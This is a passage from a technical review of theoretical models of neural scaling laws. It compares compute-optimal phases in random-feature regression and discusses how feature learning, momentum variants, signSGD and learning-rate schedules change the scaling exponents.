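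The aligned-feature term is the time bottleneck, which is the loss curve that training would follow if the features were the original modes. The capacity term is the loss that remains no matter how long training lasts.

The distorted-feature term appears only when $a>b+1$. The random matrix spreads a share of order $1/N$ of the leading modes over many directions, including some along which training is slow. This share decays like a target that weights every mode equally, with $b$ replacing $a$ in the time exponent. Training can reduce it until $t$ is about $N^b$, when it has fallen to $N^{-b}$, the capacity limit for easy targets. The term has the same $1/N$ form as the early correction in the dynamical model, but Bordelon and colleagues left that correction out when they divided the compute budget.

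The SGD noise term decays like a target with $a=2b$. Noise enters mode $k$ in proportion to $\lambda_k$, and the loss weights errors in that mode by $\lambda_k$, so mode $k$ contributes noise to the loss in proportion to $\lambda_k^2\propto k^{-2b}$. SGD noise therefore decays more slowly than the aligned part of the target when $a>2b$.

### The phases

At the compute-optimal point two of the four terms are in balance. Which two depends on $a$ and $b$, and each phase is a region of the $(a,b)$ plane with its own scaling law. The main phases for $b>1$ are these:

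| Phase | Condition | Terms in balance | Model size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $a<b+1$ | aligned features, capacity | $C^{1/(1+b)}$ | $C^{-(a-1)/(1+b)}$ |
| II | $b+1<a<2b$ | aligned features, distorted features | $C^{(a-b)/a}$ | $C^{-(a-1)/a}$ |
| III | $a>b+1$ and $a>2b$ | SGD noise, distorted features | $C^{1/2}$ | $C^{-(2b-1)/(2b)}$ |

Phase Ia reproduces the rule of Bordelon and colleagues. It includes every target with $a<2$ and every target that weights all modes equally, since then $a=b$. The values of $a$ that Spigler and colleagues measured on images, 1.36 and 1.07, would fall in this phase for any $b$ above 1. The best strategy in this phase is to train each model until its loss nearly reaches the plateau.

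In phases II and III, it is better to stop training sooner, because once the distorted features dominate the loss, spending compute on a larger model reduces the loss more than further training does. The optimal exponent for model size rises from $1/(1+b)$ at the start of phase II to $1/2$ at its end. In phase III, an even easier target no longer improves the compute exponent, because SGD noise limits how fast the loss falls. In all the phases in the table, a batch of one sample and the largest stable learning rate make the best use of compute.

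When $b$ is below 1, the total variance grows without limit as $M$ increases. The Paquettes, Xiao and Pennington therefore kept $M$ proportional to $N$ and reduced the learning rate as $N^{-(1-b)}$. They found four more phases, none of which is affected by distorted features. SGD noise matters in two of them, IVa and IVb, and in IVb it is so strong that it is worth enlarging the model even before the capacity limit matters. In phase Ib, which has $a<b+1$, the smaller learning rate raises the number of steps needed to learn $N$ modes from $N^b$ to $N$, so the optimal model size is again $C^{1/2}$. If $a$ is also below 1, the plateau does not shrink as the model grows, and there is no power law.

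In phases Ib, III and IVa, $N\propto C^{1/2}$ regardless of the exact values of $a$ and $b$. These phases cover a large part of the plane, and the Paquettes, Xiao and Pennington saw this as a possible universal law and a theoretical confirmation of the Chinchilla rule. The allocation matches that rule, but the loss exponents match those of language models in fewer cases. Liu and Gore's fits for language models give a loss that falls as $C^{-1/6}$, while the loss falls faster than $C^{-1/2}$ in phase III and at least as fast as about $C^{-0.29}$ in phase IVa. Of the three phases, only Ib, where the loss falls as $C^{-(a-1)/2}$, can match the fits, which it does at $a=4/3$. Phase Ia comes close to the same behaviour when $b$ is just above 1.

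### A case that separates the two theories

The *4+3 Phases* parameters $\alpha=\beta=0.7$ correspond to $b=1.4$ and $a=2.8$, on the border between phases II and III. The four-term formula gives a loss proportional to $C^{-0.643}$ and a model size proportional to $C^{0.5}$. The two-term formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives $C^{-0.75}$ and $C^{0.417}$. If compute increases a thousandfold, the loss falls by a factor of 85 under the four-term formula and 178 under the two-term formula.

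The Paquettes, Xiao and Pennington trained models with 200 to 12,800 features and applied Hoffmann's fitting methods to the results. The measured loss exponent was 0.648, and two methods of estimating the model-size exponent gave 0.508 and 0.525. These results clearly favour the four-term formula for easy targets. Changing only the capacity term in the two-term formula, from $N^{-(a-1)}$ to $N^{-b}$, would lower the predicted loss exponent to 0.67. Most of the discrepancy therefore comes from the capacity term, and the rest from the missing terms.

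### Which exponent for model size?

The two groups derived different capacity limits. Bordelon and colleagues found that the loss of a fully trained model falls as $N^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}$, the same form as for data. In *4+3 Phases*, it falls as $N^{-\min(a-1,\,b)}$. The two results agree when $a \le b+1$.

Later work supports $\min(a-1,b)$. Atanasov and Pehlevan, who had both worked on the dynamical model, derived it with Zavatone-Veth in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*. Their formulas also show why the error scales differently with features than with data. As in kernel regression, a shortage of data leaves errors in the leading modes that shrink as $\kappa^2$. A shortage of features leaves an unsquared fraction $\kappa/(\lambda_k+\kappa)$ of mode $k$ unlearned, so these errors shrink only as $\kappa$, or $N^{-b}$. The symmetry between $N$ and $D$ that Maloney and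 colleagues found therefore does not extend to easy targets.

For such targets, a finite model size also raises the loss long before $N$ becomes the bottleneck. Even when $N$ is larger than $D$, the randomness of the features adds a term of about $D^{-b}\cdot D/N$ to the loss. With $a=4$ and $b=2$, this term overtakes the ordinary data term, $D^{-3}$, once $D$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt N$. For a model with 10,000 features, this happens at about 100 samples, up to a constant factor. Ensembling reduces this error because it varies from one set of random features to another.

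Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved a formula for the test error of ridge regression with random features. The formula's relative error is typically of order $N^{-1/2}+D^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. The formula allows nonlinear features and infinitely many latent dimensions, but the proof needs a technical assumption that many nonlinear models violate, about how the features fluctuate. The rates they derived from the formula include the same exponent, $\min(a-1,b)$.

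The disagreement seems to come from approximations made after solving the model. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon, Courtney Paquette and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the two groups, recovered the full formulas of both 2024 papers from one derivation. The main difficulty was that the matrices for the random features and the sampled data do not commute, so the test loss at finite $N$, $D$ and $t$ depends on a product of two matrix inverses at different frequencies. Bordelon and colleagues had already handled such products with mean-field theory, while *4+3 Phases*, which assumes unlimited data, needed only one inverse at a time. Atanasov and colleagues noted that finite model size and SGD noise can make the loss fall more slowly with training time than the simplest calculation implies, but they did not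 state a new exponent for model size.

### Unproved steps and drifting exponents

The proofs in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* apply to the deterministic approximation, in which a fixed formula replaces the inverse of the random matrix. Simulated training curves follow that approximation very closely, but its accuracy for this problem remained unproved. The Paquettes, Xiao and Pennington expected a proof to need a custom analysis.

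The exponents are also limiting values for very large models, and convergence to them can be slow. The measured exponents were still changing at the amount of compute an Nvidia A100 chip delivers in a day. Exponents from the exact solution of the deterministic equation drifted too, so the drift is not a flaw in the simulations. Near a boundary between phases, it can persist over an extremely large range of compute. The four-term formula predicted the size and direction of the drift in the tested case, $b=1.4$ and $a=3.8$.

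The Paquettes, Xiao and Pennington judged that about 1,000 features are enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable. For comparison, Kaplan's entire compute exponent for language models was 0.050. A line that is straight on logarithmic axes over several orders of magnitude may therefore still not have its final slope. They offered this as a warning about scaling laws measured on real networks.

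### Noisy labels and reused data

With a constant learning rate, label noise eventually stops further compute from reducing the loss. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, studied a single pass in which the learning rate shrinks geometrically. As Defilippis and colleagues restate the result, for $a<b+1$ and an initial learning rate of order 1, the loss above the noise floor is approximately

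$$K^{-(a-1)}+\frac{K}{D},\qquad K=\min\!\left(N,\,D^{1/b}\right).$$

$K$ is the number of modes learned, and $K/D$ is the error due to label noise. For $a\le b$, the second term is never of larger order than the first, so label noise does not change the scaling law. For $a$ between $b$ and $b+1$, the noise term can dominate.

These are the rates of ridge regression with a fixed ridge. Defilippis and colleagues found the same correspondence for phases Ia, II and III at the compute-optimal model size, counting one sample per step. Ridge regression with a well-chosen ridge achieves a faster rate with the same number of samples, so one pass of SGD does not use all the information in the samples. But one pass takes less compute than training to convergence, so it can still be the better choice when compute is scarce and data are plentiful.

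The opposite situation, with a fixed dataset and noisy training, is the subject of Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*. Their model has no random projection, so the student has all the features that determine the label. They used the whole dataset at every step and added random noise of strength $T$ to the weight updates. For a target that weights all modes equally, the error from unlearned modes falls approximately as $(Dt)^{-(b-1)/b}$. ($D$ multiplies $t$ because their gradient adds up the samples' contributions instead of averaging them.) Meanwhile the noise accumulates in the weights, adding an error that grows as $t^{1/b}$. The test loss is lowest at

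$$t^*=\frac{b-1}{2bT}.$$

The best stopping time thus depends on the noise and the spectrum but not on the amount of data or the number of features. For $b=1.5$ it is $1/(6T)$, so halving the noise $T$ doubles it. The loss at that time falls as $(D/T)^{-(b-1)/b}$, apart from a correction for the finite number of features, so halving the noise lowers the loss as much as doubling the data. A stronger ridge made the test loss rise less after its minimum but hardly changed when the minimum occurred or how low it was.

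Kramp and colleagues confirmed the stopping rule in simulations with 100 features and 100 samples. The scaling formulas ignore random differences between the sampled and true covariance, which slow learning. In the simulations, finite-size effects noticeably shifted the minimum loss.

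## Late 2024 to 2026: learned features, better optimisers and tests on real networks

### The ResNet test

Bordelon and colleagues also checked their dynamical model against real networks in the 2024 paper. They used Wide ResNets, a family of convolutional image networks, to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, an extended version of CIFAR-10. They first computed the networks' neural tangent kernels before training. The kernel eigenvalues fell as $k^{-2.0}$, and the share of the target outside the first $k$ modes fell as $k^{-0.15}$. This gives $b\approx2.0$ and $a\approx1.15$, so the compute exponent $(a-1)/(1+b)$ should be 0.05. Linearised versions of the networks followed this prediction closely.

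When the features could change, the networks improved substantially faster with compute, and their kernels kept changing throughout training. The theory had passed its test in the lazy regime, but these networks did better outside it. The difference matters a good deal when slopes are this shallow, since with an exponent of 0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only 29%.

### Letting the features change

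Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, made the random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ trainable. The model's prediction is

$$f(x,t)=\frac1N\,w(t)\cdot\mathbf{A}(t)\,\psi(x).$$

SGD updates the weights $w$ as before and also updates $\mathbf{A}$, at a relative speed $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the features stop changing and the model reduces to the earlier one.

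Every update to $\mathbf{A}$ includes a factor $\mathbf{A}(0)^\top\mathbf{A}(0)/N$, which confines the features to combinations of the $N$ initial ones. Training can therefore strengthen some initial features relative to others, but it cannot create new ones. Without this restriction, a model with a single feature could turn that feature into the whole target, so model size would not limit what the model could learn. This narrow kind of feature learning is still enough to change the exponents for some targets.

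Whether a target benefits depends on the size of the weights it needs. Since $(w^*_k)^2\propto k^{b-a}$, the sum of the squared weights is infinite for hard targets ($a<b+1$), so the learned weights keep growing as training reaches further modes. The updates to $\mathbf{A}$ are proportional to $w$, so the features grow too, which speeds up the learning of all the remaining modes.

The new exponent follows from a consistency argument. Suppose the loss falls as $t^{-\chi}$ with $\chi<1$. The kernel then grows as $t^{1-\chi}$, and the accumulated progress on mode $k$ is of order $\lambda_k t^{2-\chi}$ instead of $\lambda_k t$. By time $t$ the model has learned about $t^{(2-\chi)/b}$ modes, which leaves a loss of $t^{-(2-\chi)(a-1)/b}$. This must equal $t^{-\chi}$, so

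$$\chi=\frac{2(a-1)}{a-1+b}.$$

With fixed features the exponent is $(a-1)/b$, so feature learning multiplies it by $2b/(a-1+b)$. This factor is almost 2 for the hardest targets and falls to 1 at $a=b+1$. For easier targets ($a>b+1$), the weights stay finite and the kernel stops growing, so feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent.

The compute exponents for $b>1$ follow the phases of the earlier theory:

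| Target | Condition | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (phase Ia) | $a<b+1$ | $(a-1)/(b+1)$ | $2(a-1)/(a+b+1)$ |
| Easy (phase II) | $b+1<a<2b$ | $(a-1)/a$ | the same |
| Super-easy (phase III) | $a>2b$ | $(2b-1)/(2b)$ | the same |

The ResNet task was hard in this sense. For $b=2$ and $a=1.15$, feature learning raises the predicted time exponent from 0.075 to 0.14 and the compute exponent from 0.05 to 0.072. With the higher compute exponent, a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 39%. The optimal model size grows as $C^{0.48}$ instead of $C^{0.33}$, because faster training leaves more of the compute budget for a larger model.

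The loss of a fully trained model still falls as $N^{-(a-1)}$ for hard targets, since the features span the same $N$ directions throughout training. In this model, feature learning saves training time but does not let a small network represent more. The steeper slope appears only at about $t=\gamma^{-1/(1-\chi)}$, which is late if the features learn slowly or the target is close to the boundary $a=b+1$.

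### Experiments with nonlinear networks

These exponents may not carry over to deep nonlinear networks, so Bordelon and colleagues first tested them on a problem in which they could set $a$ and $b$ themselves. The input was a point on a circle, and the target was a sum of cosines whose coefficients fell as $k^{-q}$, which makes $a=2q$. The network had four layers of 512 units, and its nonlinearity was a ReLU raised to the power $p$, which makes $b=2p$. For $q=1$ and an ordinary ReLU, the predicted time exponent is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for fixed features. Squaring the ReLU makes the same target harder and lowers the predicted exponent to 0.4. The measured loss curves closely matched the theory across the targets and nonlinearities tested, including easy targets, for which the theory predicts that feature learning does not improve the exponent.

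Bordelon and colleagues then turned to images, using CIFAR-5M and handwritten digits that they generated with a diffusion model. On the digits, the new exponent described training well. On CIFAR-5M, it held at first, but networks with strong feature learning later improved faster than predicted. They suggested that real networks may learn features outside the span of the initial ones, which cannot happen in their model.

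The theory also implies that feature learning preserves the ranking of architectures. The exponent $\chi$ rises with $(a-1)/b$, so if one architecture's loss falls faster than another's in the lazy regime, it should also fall faster when both learn features. If this holds widely, engineers could compare candidate architectures by their initial kernels, with little compute. Bordelon and colleagues thought the idea still needed much more testing.

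Other solvable models depart further from kernel regression. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed shallow quadratic and diagonal networks by relating them to known problems in recovering sparse signals and low-rank matrices. They mapped how the error scales with the number of samples and the strength of weight decay, and found several regimes separated by crossovers and plateaus. They also linked these regimes to the spectrum of the trained weights, which gives a theoretical basis for earlier observations that power-law tails in this spectrum accompany good generalisation.

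In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) model a linear transformer that infers a new regression rule from examples in its input. If the data's covariance varies between inputs, width and depth each have their own power law, and the best depth grows as the width to the power $b$.

### Momentum that lengthens during training

Like feature learning, a better training algorithm can change the scaling exponents, even when the features stay fixed. Momentum methods move the weights along a running average of past gradients. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary momentum, whose averaging window has a fixed length, has the same exponents as SGD. It acts like a larger learning rate, so it improves only the constant in front of the power law.

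Their alternative, called DANA, lengthens the averaging window in proportion to the time already spent training. A long average also accumulates gradient noise, which can make training unstable. To keep it stable, a constant learning rate for the momentum term can be at most of order $1/N$, and momentum then has no visible effect for roughly the first $N$ steps. But after $t$ steps, training has reached only about $t^{1/b}$ modes, so Ferbach and colleagues replaced $N$ with this smaller number and let the momentum rate decay as $t^{-1/b}$.

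In the loss formula, $t$ steps of this method count as about

$$\left(\int_0^t s^{-1/(2b)}\,ds\right)^2\propto t^{\,2-1/b}$$

steps of SGD. For $b=2$ the effective time is $t^{1.5}$. A model with 10,000 features then needs about 200,000 steps to learn all the modes within its reach, compared with 100 million for SGD and a million for the version with a constant momentum rate (all up to constant factors). In phase Ia with $a=b=2$, the compute exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.43. The gain disappears as $b$ approaches 1, and whether any such method can beat SGD's exponents for $b<1$ is an open question.

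Ferbach and colleagues did see a gain outside the model when they trained two-layer LSTMs, an older kind of language network, on C4, a large collection of web text. They varied the power with which the momentum rate decayed. Training diverged for powers below 0.6, had a better compute exponent than SGD between 0.6 and 0.9, and matched SGD at 1. Ordinary momentum also matched SGD. The theory predicts this pattern. However, the best power, 0.7, would correspond to $b\approx1.4$, and they did not measure $b$ independently for the LSTMs. They also did not combine DANA with Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models.

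Adam is hard to analyse because it scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, studied signSGD, a simpler related optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Its steps do not shrink as the loss falls, so the modes take less time to learn, and a time exponent of $x$ becomes $2x/(2-x)$. The noise doesn't shrink either, so at a fixed learning rate the loss cannot fall below a certain level.

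When the learning rate is tuned for each model size, signSGD can have a better compute exponent than SGD where SGD noise is the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. The image tasks measured so far lie in phase Ia, where noise is not the bottleneck, so it is unclear how much practical networks would gain from signSGD. In simulations by Ferbach and colleagues, Adam itself appeared to have the same exponents as SGD.

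### The best learning-rate schedule

In practice, engineers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, calculated the best way to do this for one-pass SGD with noisy labels. For a constant learning rate $\eta$ and a run of $T$ steps, the loss above the noise floor is approximately

$$(\eta T)^{-(a-1)/b}+\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{m},$$

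where $\sigma^2$ is the noise and $m$ the batch size. A high rate learns more modes, while a low rate leaves less noise in the weights. The best constant compromise gives a loss of $T^{-(a-1)/(a-1+b)}$.

A schedule can avoid most of this compromise by learning fast early on and removing the noise at the end. Bordelon and Mori used optimal control theory, which finds the best whole trajectory instead of the best single setting, and obtained a loss of $T^{-(a-1)/\max(a,b)}$. There are two cases, which they also call easy and hard, although here the boundary is $a=b$:

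- If $a>b$, the learning rate should fall smoothly to zero as $(1-t/T)^{2b-1}$, from a starting value that is lower for longer runs.
- If $a<b$, the rate should stay at the largest stable value for most of the run and then fall. The fraction of the run spent lowering it shrinks as $T^{-(b-a)/(2b-1)}$.

The second schedule closely resembles warmup-stable-decay, a popular schedule for language models, but without the warmup. For $a=3.5$ and $b=5$, the exponent improves from 1/3 to 1/2, so making a run ten times longer cuts the excess loss by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.2. The shape of the decay affects only the constant factor in the loss, provided the learning rate falls to zero fast enough. But the schedule must depend on the planned length of the run. Schedules that fall as a power of the elapsed time do no better than a constant rate, even with the best choice of power.

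On real networks, Bordelon and Mori tested how the best learning rate changes with run length, rather than the exponents themselves. For ResNets on CIFAR-5M, the best starting rate hardly changed with run length when the schedule ended in a decay, as the theory predicts for $a<b$. This agrees with the slopes measured in 2024. For a transformer of 125 million parameters trained on C4, longer runs needed a lower starting rate even with a decay, as expected for $a>b$. The transformer result is weaker evidence because those runs used Adam, which the theory does not cover, but it is consistent with the values implied by Liu and Gore's fits ($a=4/3$) and Hoffmann's allocations ($b$ up to about 1.17).

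### Is a spectrum too coarse a description?

Most of these models reduce a dataset to two exponents. Gaussian noise with the same $a$ and $b$ as English text would produce the same scaling curve, although it contains no grammar or facts to learn. The objection is that the theory may explain why the loss falls smoothly but explain almost nothing about what a network learns.

Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, provide a sharper version of this objection, because in their model the spectrum does not even determine the scaling law. Each latent feature is usually zero, as a rare technical word is absent from most documents. Feature $k$ appears with probability $k^{-c}$, and its size when present is set so that its variance is $k^{-b}$. If $c>1$, then $D$ samples contain only about $D^{1/c}$ different features, and a model cannot learn the weight of a feature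 it has never encountered. With equal weights on all features ($a=b$), the loss is

$$L\approx N^{-(b-1)}+D^{-(b-1)/c}.$$

For $c=2$, 10,000 samples reveal fewer than 200 features. With $b=3.3$, the exponent is 2.3 for model size but 1.15 for data, whereas Gaussian data with the same spectrum would give 2.3 for both. Sous and Winer also ran the test with a random ReLU layer. The fitted exponents were about 1.5 for model size and 1.2 for data, so there was still a gap, but a much smaller one.

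Defenders of the spectral approach can answer that the relevant spectrum is that of the network's kernel, not that of the raw data. The kernel's modes are generally nonlinear functions of the input, so its spectrum can reflect structure that the covariance of the pixels misses. For example, if a feature is the product of two pixels, its variance depends on a fourth-order moment of the pixel values. The ResNet test supports this answer, since two slopes measured before training were enough to predict the compute exponent of the linearised networks.

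Experiments by Paquette and colleagues suggest that the spectrum is also fairly robust. When they replaced CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian data of the same covariance and passed both through a random ReLU layer, the resulting spectra agreed to within a few percent. In trained networks, every layer still had nearly a power-law spectrum, but the exponent changed from 1.35 for the input images to between 1.40 and 1.53 in the last layer, depending on the architecture. The experiments measured spectra, not losses, so they do not answer Sous and Winer. Paquette and colleagues describe the spectrum as one of several influences on scaling, alongside the target, the training algorithm and feature learning.

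### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rival account, in which a network learns discrete skills, called quanta, in order of how often they are useful. If skill $k$ is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills has a loss roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$ from the skills it lacks. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ with the parameter count $N$. If each skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn, $D$ samples are enough for about $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

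A parity problem is to determine whether the number of ones among a few chosen bits is odd or even. When small networks were trained on a mixture of these problems whose frequencies followed a power law, they learned each problem abruptly, yet the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence for language models is less direct. If the loss exponent for model size were 1/3, the exponent for data would be 1/4, and the best model size would grow with compute as $C^{0.43}$, a little more slowly than Hoffmann estimated.

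The sum over missing skills has the same form as the sum over missing modes, and the strongest defence of the spectral account is that regression can reproduce the skill account's exponents exactly. In the sparse model of Sous and Winer, if every feature has the same size whenever it appears, then $c=b$, and the exponents are $b-1$ for model size and $(b-1)/b$ for data. With $b=\alpha+1$, these are the exponents of Michaud and colleagues. We therefore cannot tell from a smooth loss curve which account is right.

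Gradual learning of individual modes does not clearly distinguish the accounts either. In the dynamical model with unlimited features and data, the error in a mode falls from 90% to 10% of its initial value as training time grows about 22-fold. On a logarithmic axis covering many orders of magnitude, this fall looks like a fairly sudden step.

The reply is weakest for the parity problems. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of a hundred, and a model with random features must spread its capacity over all of them because its features are fixed before training. A network that learns features can concentrate on the three bits that matter. The solvable model of feature learning does not capture this advantage, since its features stay within the span of the initial ones.
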